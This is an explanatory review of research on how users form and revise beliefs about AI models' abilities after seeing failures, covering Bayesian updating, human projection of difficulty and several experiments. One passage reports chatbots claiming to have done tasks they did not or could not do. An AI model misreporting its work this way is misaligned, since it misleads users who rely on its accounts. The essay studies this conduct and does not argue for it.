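# How Users Infer the Limits of AI Systems from Their Failures

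## What capability beliefs are and how they are measured

A capability belief is a person's estimate of how likely an AI system is to succeed at a given task. People who use AI assistants see only a small sample of what these systems do, and they infer the rest from that sample, including any errors in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the assistant answers two. The user can see that the correct answer is three, concludes that a system that makes this mistake can't be trusted to read a contract, and reads the contract without its help.

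*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that even the largest language models have made this well-known mistake, and that most people blame tokenization. Before a model receives text, software splits it into tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, so GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the same explanation. If it is right, the miscount is poor evidence about the contract, since reading a contract seldom depends on spelling. But in *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of character-level tasks, counting performance was more closely related to how many times the letter occurred than to how the word was split. Specialists therefore disagree about the cause, and the user sees only the wrong answer. The user's belief can also become outdated.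 By January 2026, according to Rabe and colleagues, many models had improved on the strawberry question, although recent ones still failed on small variants.

### Definitions

The user in this example has a mental model of the assistant, a working picture used to predict what it will do. In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman argued that such models need not be technically accurate as long as they work. He found that they are incomplete and unstable, and that people tend to confuse one device with another. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) apply the term to AI, where it covers a person's beliefs about the system and expectations about the results of using it.

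A capability belief is the part of the mental model that one can write as a number. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write *b*(*x* | *f*) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model *f* will respond correctly to question *x*. After the person sees the model's response to another question *x′*, the belief becomes *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). The difference between the two numbers is how much the observation changed the belief. In the example, *x′* is the strawberry question and *x* is the contract. Probability theory addresses how much the two numbers should differ.

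A capability belief is a user's picture of the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs on which it succeeds and those on which it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a hospital classifier that is always wrong for young patients with low blood pressure and always right for everyone else. A doctor who knows this overrides the classifier for those patients and accepts its advice for the rest. A doctor who is mistaken about the boundary may accept the output where it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it where it is right (under-reliance). Research on automation has long called much the same errors "misuse" and "disuse". As an example of misuse, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when the navigation system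 malfunctioned. This is a case of automation bias, which means accepting a system's output or silence in place of one's own checking. As an example of disuse, the paper mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

Calibration is the match between how often a person expects success and how often it occurs. If a user gives each of fifty tasks an 80% chance of success, and the assistant succeeds on forty, the user is well calibrated. But a user can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which tasks will fail, for example by giving every task a 50% chance when the assistant succeeds on half of them. Lee and See, who discuss the calibration of trust, add two terms for what calibration leaves out. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and functional specificity is how far that trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole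 system. The strawberry user has low functional specificity because they lowered their rating of the entire assistant for a fault in one function.

Whether to rely on a system also depends on what is at stake. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and declining the advice earned nothing. Accepting therefore makes money on average only when the recommendation has a more than 80% chance of being correct. A participant who puts that chance at 75% should decline, even though they expect the system to be right. The user with the contract may be in the same position, since missing a clause can be far worse than spending an hour reading.

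### Kinds of failure and their causes

A failure can reach the user as a wrong answer, a refusal or a partial answer. A wrong answer contains false content presented as true, so the user has to know better or check. A refusal may stem from inability, uncertainty or policy. A partial answer leaves out some of what the user asked for, and the omission is sometimes visible. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists incomplete output among the features that might help people detect a bad translation. But a contract summary that leaves out a clause can look complete.

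*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) identifies five recurring ways chatbots respond to requests beyond their built-in abilities. They may refuse, answer with qualifications, steer the user to a different task, attempt the task without mentioning any limitation, or claim to have done something they did not or could not do. This last response, fabricated compliance, counts as a wrong answer, but a user who fails to notice the fabrication will record a success. An answer with qualifications is not necessarily a failure, because its content may be correct.

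Whatever form the failure takes, the user has to decide what caused it. The system may be unable to do the task, its developer's policy may forbid it, the user may have asked badly, or the system may have failed by chance on something it usually gets right. These explanations lead to different behaviour. Someone who decides that the assistant cannot count letters stops asking it to, and may assume it cannot do other tasks either. Someone who blames a policy learns about the product's rules but almost nothing about its ability. A user who blames the prompt rewrites it, and one who blames chance tries again.

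Some evidence suggests that people use several of these explanations. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) asked students why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text. Some students pointed to how the model works, including its randomness, and some to a bad prompt. Others had misconceptions, such as that the model "searches the web". In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 12% of reactions to a factual error attributed it to human error such as unclear input. One user in the programming conversations kept insisting that the model could do what it had just declined to do, which suggests that users do not always take a refusal to mean that the model is incapable.

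Few measures separate these explanations. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did so with a questionnaire for participants in a diagram-drawing experiment. One answer was that the tool could do the task but the participant could not work out the prompt, and another was that the tool could not do it with any prompt. People who gave these different answers might choose the same low number on an ordinary scale of expected success.

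### Why assistants are harder to learn than calculators

Anthis and colleagues observe that a calculator is very unlike a person, superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language, yet people rely on it without hesitation because it behaves as they expect. But the experienced users Norman watched were less confident, pressing the clear key several times and writing down partial results that the machine could have stored. They were mostly unsure what the keys and registers did, and did not doubt that the machine could multiply. An alarm is simpler still, because it has one function and can fail only by sounding when it should not or staying silent when it should sound.

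A general-purpose assistant has no such short list of jobs. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a language model to answer clients' emails and finds no benchmark for the task. The owner has to extrapolate from a few trials, which is risky because the assistant may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard, a pattern often called the "jagged frontier". Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, contrast the strawberry error with ChatGPT's pass in an MBA course at Wharton. A person who could pass the course would be unlikely to make that error. They use the term "human projection" for the assumption that tasks that are hard or similar for people are also hard or similar for an AI system.

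The same request can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Bansal and colleagues call such an error boundary stochastic, meaning that no set of features the user can see cleanly separates successes from failures. Some of this apparent randomness has a hidden cause, since Bansal and colleagues point out that cases that look identical to a person can differ for the system. For example, Rabe and colleagues list variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capital letters, a leading space or a punctuation mark, which GPT-4's tokenizer represents with 22 distinct tokens. A user who typed the word twice, once with a capital, might get two different answers and attribute the difference to chance.

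Another problem is that the system changes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had to use GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because GPT-4.5 had become obsolete. Ordinary users face the same turnover, often without a change in the product's name. New tools also change the error boundary. For example, an assistant that can write and run a short program has an easy way to count letters, regardless of how its tokenizer splits words.

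### What the measures capture

Norman distinguished a user's mental model from the scientist's conceptualisation of it, which is "a model of a model". Every measure of capability beliefs is such a conceptualisation, and each uses a different behaviour as evidence.

The most direct method is to ask people to predict success. Vafa and colleagues asked respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to another question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks. Researchers can compare these estimates with the system's actual performance to test calibration. But the questions had to have a single correct answer that a computer could verify, which excludes much of what people use assistants for, such as contract review. The survey question may also prompt a belief the respondent would never otherwise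 have formed.

Bids can measure people's predictions with money at stake. Anthis and colleagues had 577 participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors, and then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and participants who bid at least that much paid the drawn price rather than their bid, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than the chance was worth to them. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. For a person indifferent to risk and effort, those bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, but participants had just seen the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The bids probably varied less than the observed success rates because they reflected more than beliefs about the tool. Participants had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their own skill would have lowered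 their bids, as would a dislike of gambling.

Other experiments record whether people take advice. Jones and colleagues had participants answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an advisor, and then answer again. Accepting advice is close to what matters in practice, but it depends on people's confidence in their own answer and the strength of the argument as well as their view of the advisor. In one experiment, some participants conversed with a language model while others saw only a line stating its answer. Among those who had received consistently correct advice and had been able to verify it, 67% adopted the advisor's position after a conversation and 25% after seeing only the answer, even though the two advisors had been equally accurate.

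Trust ratings are easy to collect and common. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. They define reliance as behaviour. Trust only partly predicts reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

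Interviews can recover reasoning that numerical measures miss, including which of the four causes a user had in mind, though people may later give neater reasons than they had at the time. Chat logs show what users typed when they weren't performing for a researcher but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A user who stops replying, for example, may have got what they wanted or given up. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) favour prediction tasks followed by interviews, which seems the most sensible combination for studying users' mental models. Even then, laboratory results may not generalise far. Steyvers and Kumar note that many studies use simulated AI systems with preset accuracy, low stakes and a single session.

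### Why the measures can disagree

Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, with other factors also influencing each step. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine they distrust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. The study attributes this to the social ease of consulting a machine. The researchers would have been wrong to infer the students' trust from their use, or their use from their trust.

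Liking and satisfaction can also differ from capability beliefs. In the experiment with hints, participants found the conversational advisor more likeable than the bare hints and judged it more likely to be mistaken, yet they followed it more often. A satisfaction survey would have missed their doubts about its accuracy. The evidence from the bidding experiment is weaker. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did, while the difference in bids was about one cent and not statistically significant. Both effects were small and in the same direction, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect on bids.

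In one field experiment with a chatbot that answers parents' questions, Dreyfuss and Raux measured participants' beliefs about its performance, their trust in it, whether they chose to receive a link to it, and whether they later used it. Among participants who had seen its more understandable mistakes, 49% chose the link and 3.3% later used the chatbot. The second figure may be somewhat low because the researchers identified returning participants by IP address and would have missed anyone who came back on a different network.

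## What a failure should tell an observer

Whether the strawberry user was right to distrust the assistant with a contract depends on how often an assistant that reads contracts well would miscount letters. If good contract readers almost never make this mistake, the error is strong evidence against the assistant. If they make it about as often as poor ones do, it is almost no evidence at all. Bayes' rule, the part of probability theory that covers such updates, expresses this with odds, meaning the chance that a system is strong divided by the chance that it is weak:

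odds after a failure = odds before × (chance that a strong system fails ÷ chance that a weak system fails)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The closer it is to zero, the more the failure counts against the system, and a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. To estimate it, an observer needs to know roughly how often strong and weak systems fail at the task. Most people have far more practice guessing such rates for other people than for AI systems.

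### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux set out a simple model of how people judge one another's performance. Within a domain such as mathematics, each person has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model comes from item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, apply to language models:

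P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

Here *θ* is ability and *β* is difficulty, on the same scale. The chance of success is 50% when the two are equal, 88% when ability is two units higher than difficulty, and 12% when it is two units lower.

Dreyfuss and Raux add the condition that, as tasks get harder, a strong performer's success rate falls proportionally less than a weak performer's. Success on a hard task is therefore better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one. For failures, the ratio of the strong performer's failure rate to the weak performer's must be lowest on easy tasks. (The February 2025 version of their paper prints this second inequality backwards, but their predictions require the direction given here.) The Rasch model meets both conditions.

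Suppose a strong system solves 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, a weak system solves 60% and 20%, and an observer initially thinks a system is equally likely to be either. The strong system fails 5% of easy tasks and the weak one fails 40%, so after a failure on an easy task, the odds that the system is strong are 1 to 8, an 11% chance. On hard tasks the failure rates are 30% and 80%, so after a failure the odds are 3 to 8, a 27% chance.

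A failure on one task also changes the observer's expectations for other tasks. If reading a contract is a hard task, the observer's capability belief for it starts at 45%, midway between 70% and 20%. It drops to 26% after the system fails an easy task and to 34% after it fails a hard one. The observer has not seen the system read any contracts, so the belief falls only because the observer assumes that both tasks draw on the same ability.

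### Projecting human difficulty

This reasoning is sound as long as the observer knows which tasks are easy for the system. Human projection is the same reasoning with human difficulty put in place of the system's own. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × true AI difficulty

The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 0 the observer knows exactly what the system finds hard, and at 1 they judge it as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from an observer who has only a vague impression of what is hard for AI and supplements it with what is hard for people. That is a reasonable starting guess for someone with little experience of a system, but how much it misleads them depends on how far the two kinds of difficulty differ.

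Now suppose that the strong system actually solves 80% of tasks and the weak one 45%, regardless of how hard people find them. Any failure then has a likelihood ratio of 20 to 55, which gives a 27% chance that the system is strong. An observer who assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI still uses the earlier rates.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the system is strong, projecting human difficulty | Chance that the system is strong, using the true rates |
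|---|---|---|
| Failure on a task easy for people | 11% | 27% |
| Failure on a task hard for people | 27% | 27% |
| Success on a task easy for people | 61% | 64% |
| Success on a task hard for people | 78% | 64% |

People who assume that an AI system finds the same tasks hard as they do will judge it much too harshly when it fails at an easy task and be too impressed when it succeeds at a hard one. Two people could therefore form opposite mistaken beliefs about the same assistant if one first sees it miscount the r's in "strawberry" and the other first hears that it passed an MBA course.

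With the true rates, the system has a 54% chance of reading the contract correctly after one failure of any kind. After an easy failure, the projecting observer puts the chance at 26%, partly because they underrate the system and partly because they assume that a document people find hard is also hard for the system.

### How closely AI difficulty follows human difficulty

ChatGPT 3.5 had similarly flat success rates in August 2023, when Dreyfuss and Raux gave it 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, against 67% for people recruited online, and it failed about a fifth of the questions however hard people found them. The share of people who got a question wrong explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. Dreyfuss and Raux caution that this was an older model and that they are not making a general claim.

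Kordi and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks to estimate, with the Rasch model, how hard each question was for the models. They then compared these difficulties with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the rank correlations were weak and some were negative. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on a set of mathematics problems, but on a benchmark of academic subjects the correlation with answer length was −0.28. The estimated difficulties did predict the accuracy of newer models left out of the estimation. So the ability model seems to describe AI systems reasonably well, provided the difficulties are estimated from AI systems. But answer length and school grade are crude proxies for the share of people who would fail a question, so the study may understate how far the questions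 that are hard for people are also hard for models.

Other comparisons find a moderate relationship. In *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, human ratings of difficulty correlated at −0.52 with models' average accuracy. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language and found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short answers, found no reliable link between how much human graders disagree on an item and how badly models grade it, and warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty". This is weaker evidence about difficulty, because graders can also disagree when a marking scheme is vague.

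The best evidence in favour of projecting human difficulty onto AI comes from software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' success on 170 tasks with the time skilled people needed. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success. Someone who expected AI to do worse on tasks that take people longer would have been right on average. The tasks took people from about a second to 30 hours, and a trend is easier to see across that range than among school mathematics questions.

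Yet a user learns from single tasks, and the time a task takes a human is a much poorer guide to those. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR updates these measurements, reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who saw it fail at a two-hour task would still know little about how it would do on the next two-hour task. Retrying the failed task would often be uninformative too, since the agent fails every time on many of these tasks.

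### How far a failure should carry

The ability model doesn't specify where a domain ends, so an observer can treat letter counting and contract reading as two tests of one ability or as unrelated tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that their model ranks all systems in the same order on every task, and that it is an open question whether AI systems can be ranked this way.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model that does not assume a general ability. In it, an AI system has the right answers at scattered points in a space of tasks and interpolates between them. Its errors are small near those points and large in the middle of wide gaps, and the user cannot see where the points are. Because the gaps vary in width, a benchmark that samples every gap equally makes the system look better than it is in everyday use, and a user who bases their starting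 belief on that benchmark will be too optimistic. Gans compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres.

In Gans's model, the user who sees a result on task *x′* revises their estimate of the error on another task *x* according to how similar they think the two are:

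change in expected error at *x* = *k*(*x*, *x′*) / (*k*(*x′*, *x′*) + *σ*²) × surprise at *x′*

The surprise is the difference between the error the user observed and the error they expected. The term *k*(*x*, *x′*) measures how strongly the user expects reliability on the two tasks to vary together, and *σ*² is the noise in the observation. Suppose *k*(*x′*, *x′*) is 1 and *σ*² is 0.25. Then 64% of the surprise carries over to the other task if *k*(*x*, *x′*) is 0.8, but only 8% if it is 0.1. A user who sets *k*(*x*, *x′*) to zero for letter counting and contracts should not change their estimate of the system's reliability on contracts because of the strawberry error.

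Narrow inferences like this avoid the strawberry user's mistake, but they make learning slow because the user has to test each region separately. Gans derives a limit on how fast a user can learn where a system is reliable, even if they always test the task they are least sure about. Learning can be quick in a narrow workflow with fixed templates but is slow in open-ended use.

The right notion of similarity and the failure rates in Bayes' rule both depend on the system, so they cannot be determined from theory. Two people can see the same error, reason correctly and still disagree if one assumes a general ability and the other assumes a collection of separate skills. Finding out who is closer requires data on actual systems, and the answer may change with a new model. An observer also cannot identify the cause of a particular failure from theory. If the user's prompt was ambiguous, both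 strong and weak systems would often have failed, so the likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

### Refusals

The same calculation works for refusals. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do what they ask. If able systems refuse such requests 30% of the time and unable ones 50%, a refusal should lower that estimate to 37.5%. But an observer who thinks able systems refuse only 2% of the time will lower it to about 4%.

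The 2% could easily come from experience with people, since a competent colleague seldom turns down a harmless request. Users rarely know how often an AI system refuses only because its developer's policy was too broad. If able and unable systems refuse equally often, a refusal is no evidence about ability. A refusal can even be evidence of ability, because a developer might block a task because its systems do it well. If able systems refused 50% of the time and unable ones 30%, a refusal would raise the belief that the system is able from 50% to 62.5%.

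### Why pessimism can outlast optimism

What people believe about a system also affects how much more of it they see. People repeat what has worked and drop what has not, so they find out when they have overrated an option, but never find out when they have underrated one, because they have stopped using it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

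Suppose users know that a strong system succeeds on 80% of tasks and a weak one on 45%, as in the earlier example. They start with even odds and quit as soon as they think their system is more likely weak than strong. Among users of a strong system, 20% see it fail on the first task, lower their estimate of the chance that it is strong to 27%, and quit. Another 16% see a success and then a failure, which lowers their estimate to 39%, and they also quit. After two tasks, 36% have given up on a good system, and because they no longer use it, their own experience can't correct them. Everyone with a weak system also quits eventually, which is the right decision.

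Learners can become too pessimistic about an option even if they don't quit altogether. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average and only once more if they were bad. The learner averages all the results, yet the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten more trials dilute a good start averaging +1 to about +0.17, while one more trial dilutes a bad start averaging −1 only to about −0.67. Learners who apply Bayes' rule are right on average as a group, but most of them still end up too pessimistic if they sample more after a good start.

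AI systems add a further problem because they improve. Gans describes an "abstention trap", in which a new version gets better at tasks that a user has learned to avoid. If the user learns only from the tasks they still delegate, and those are too different from the avoided ones to be informative, the improvement doesn't change their beliefs or behaviour. The strawberry user, who stopped asking about letters, would not notice that many later models had improved. But improvements on tasks close to those the user still delegates can lead them to try a little more.

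Users may not always end up too pessimistic, for two reasons. They hear about AI systems from other people, which can lead them to return to a tool they had abandoned. And continued use corrects optimism only if users notice the errors, since mistaking an error for a success makes them more confident. Giving a system more chances before dropping it reduces the bias against it, but Denrell and March point out that people then also persist longer with options that really are poor.

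### What people expect of AI agents

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used item response theory to study what people believe about AI. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". They earned a bonus for estimating the other's score accurately. Two-thirds of them then saw both true scores. For each topic, the researchers chose language models that scored about as well as the people in the comparison, so differences in the estimates could not come from differences in performance. Participants saw only scores, not the answers, so the study measures how people learn from an overall record rather than how they react to a particular mistake.

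On average, participants who got no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 higher than themselves, and another person only 0.8 points higher. Those who got feedback adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the sixteenth set they still rated the AI higher than an equally accurate person, by about 0.6 points when both were good at trivia and 0.2 when both were poor. Participants had no way to quit, so the experiment could not have produced a hot stove effect.

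The researchers then modelled each estimate as perceived ability minus perceived difficulty, to test whether participants assumed that the same questions were hard for the AI as for them. For participants with feedback, a model with separate difficulties for the AI predicted later estimates slightly better than one in which the AI shared the participant's own. For those without feedback, the shared-difficulty model did slightly better. These results are consistent with people projecting their own difficulties onto the AI by default and doing so less as they learn, but the differences were small. Even without feedback, participants who thought they had done badly on a set lowered their estimates for the AI much less than for another person.

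Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. A model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates slightly better than a model with one general ability, giving the actual estimates a typical probability of about 18%, against 16% for the general model and 8% for random guessing. But participants expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the true pattern across topics was nearly the same for both. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. When the less accurate AI scored lower in the first round than participants had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low.

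## Experiments on how people generalise from an AI's errors

Someone who sees an assistant miscount the letters in a word might trust it less with every task, trust it less only with spelling, or trust it as much as before. To find out which, experimenters show people a chosen error and then ask how much they trust the system with a different task, or let them decide whether to use it for that task. The earliest of these experiments used automated aids far simpler than a language model.

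### Early experiments with automated aids

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants look for targets with the help of an aid that was sometimes wrong. In their first study, the aid missed targets either on trials that people find easy or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms (reports of targets that were not there). In both studies, participants who had seen the aid err on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where they most needed its help. They also performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

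*Trust dynamics* research has since measured such changes trial by trial. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants viewed a series of images and then, on each of 40 trials, tried to tell one of them from a distractor. They answered alone, received a recommendation from an aid, answered again and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. After a failure, trust fell slightly further if the participant had answered correctly alone, though this difference was only marginally significant. After a success, trust rose further if the participant had been wrong. Participants seem to have judged how hard a trial was by their own result, as they would if they assumed that what is hard for people is also hard for the aid.

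The best-known experiments on errors compare algorithms with people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by saying that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. "Algorithm aversion" now means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the alternative. Many participants who had seen both records still chose the worse forecaster. It can be reasonable to treat a human's mistake as a lapse and an algorithm's as a permanent fault, but these participants had direct evidence of which forecaster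 was better.

Later work has narrowed the finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that the 2015 paper concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. People may well prefer an algorithm until they see it make a mistake.

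### Which observations change people's minds

A target-detection aid performs only one task, whereas the survey by Vafa and colleagues covered 79, including law, medicine, arithmetic and puzzles about shuffled objects. It could therefore measure how far people generalise from one subject to another. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, before and after seeing its answer to the other. In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most estimates did not change.

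The researchers wanted more cases in which people did change their minds. After each stage of the survey, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and then showed respondents more pairs of that kind. The full set of 18,972 judgements therefore overstates how often people generalise from one random question to another, but it does show that people generalise in regular ways. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified the pair that did about 81% of the time. A simple model that used only whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time.

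People were more likely to change their beliefs about what an AI could do after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a belief change was 0.46 if the first answer was wrong and 0.32 if it was right. These figures are predictions from a fitted model, but the survey responses followed the same pattern. The figures give the chance of any change, not its size. In one example, seeing the AI answer a basic question about colour correctly would probably not affect what people expected of it in chemistry, but seeing it fail the question would. One respondent revised their belief because the AI "had a problem with an easy question".

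Giving more weight to errors is not necessarily a bias, because people who expect a system to succeed learn little when it does. In the previous section's worked example, a success on an easy task raised the chance that the system was strong from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowered it to 11%.

More recent evidence suggests that beliefs spread further than the survey implies. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 participants use a simulated assistant for ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30%, 60% and 90% of trials respectively, and varied the order of the tasks. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the assistant's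 chance of being right next time. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher than others tended to start the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

That relationship could partly reflect some people giving high estimates on every task. But when the analysis left out participants' own previous estimates, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted their first estimate on the next one. Since the order of the tasks was random, this is better evidence that experience on one task affected expectations for another.

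Biswas and colleagues call the carry-over irrational because they assume that a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. This assumption is too strict, since a user has some reason to think that a system that is bad at one task is bad at others. In Gans's model, a user should ignore the earlier task only if they think reliability on the two tasks is unrelated. Participants also underreacted within each task, moving their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given the strength of their initial beliefs.

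Differences in design may explain why the two studies' results differ. Survey respondents saw a single answer and could keep the number they had given moments earlier. Participants in the newer experiment saw ten outcomes and then had to estimate performance on a task they had not yet been asked about. Ten errors could lower someone's opinion of the whole assistant even if one error would not have changed any of their answers. Such effects may also spread to other systems. The 2026 paper describes work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

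### Why people might get worse results from a better model

Vafa and colleagues argue that these inferences affect how useful a model is. A benchmark measures performance on a fixed set of questions, but people choose what to ask:

performance on a benchmark = Σ *p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

performance in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *t* is 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. The benchmark gives each question a fixed weight *p*(*x*). In use, the weight is *h*(*x* | *f*), the share of requests that are for question *x*. This share depends on the model because people ask what they believe the model can answer.

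Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first can only do arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions and the second 100 questions of each of the three kinds, the first is right every time and the second only two-thirds of the time.

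The second model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the first gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones. The user is worse off with the second model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the two models are equally useful.

The paper proves that such a reversal is always possible when one model is at least as good as another on every question, as long as the better model gets something wrong and the worse one gets something right. In the proof, users ask the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. The proof does not show that reversals are common.

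To look for reversals in practice, the researchers scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. For each question, the score is

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. An *α* of 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an *α* of 99 represents one who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers then scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

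At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. But at 99%, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The gap at 99% is only 0.013, the paper gives no margin of error for it, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the scores imply that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it fails, with a difference of one or two percentage points between the models. A user who needed 99% confidence would not rely on either model at just over 60%.

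The survey did not name a model, so no one reported these beliefs about GPT-4 or Alpaca. The researchers estimated them with BERT. In their calculation, beliefs differ between models only because a better model gets more of the observed questions right, which makes people more confident about its answers to other questions.

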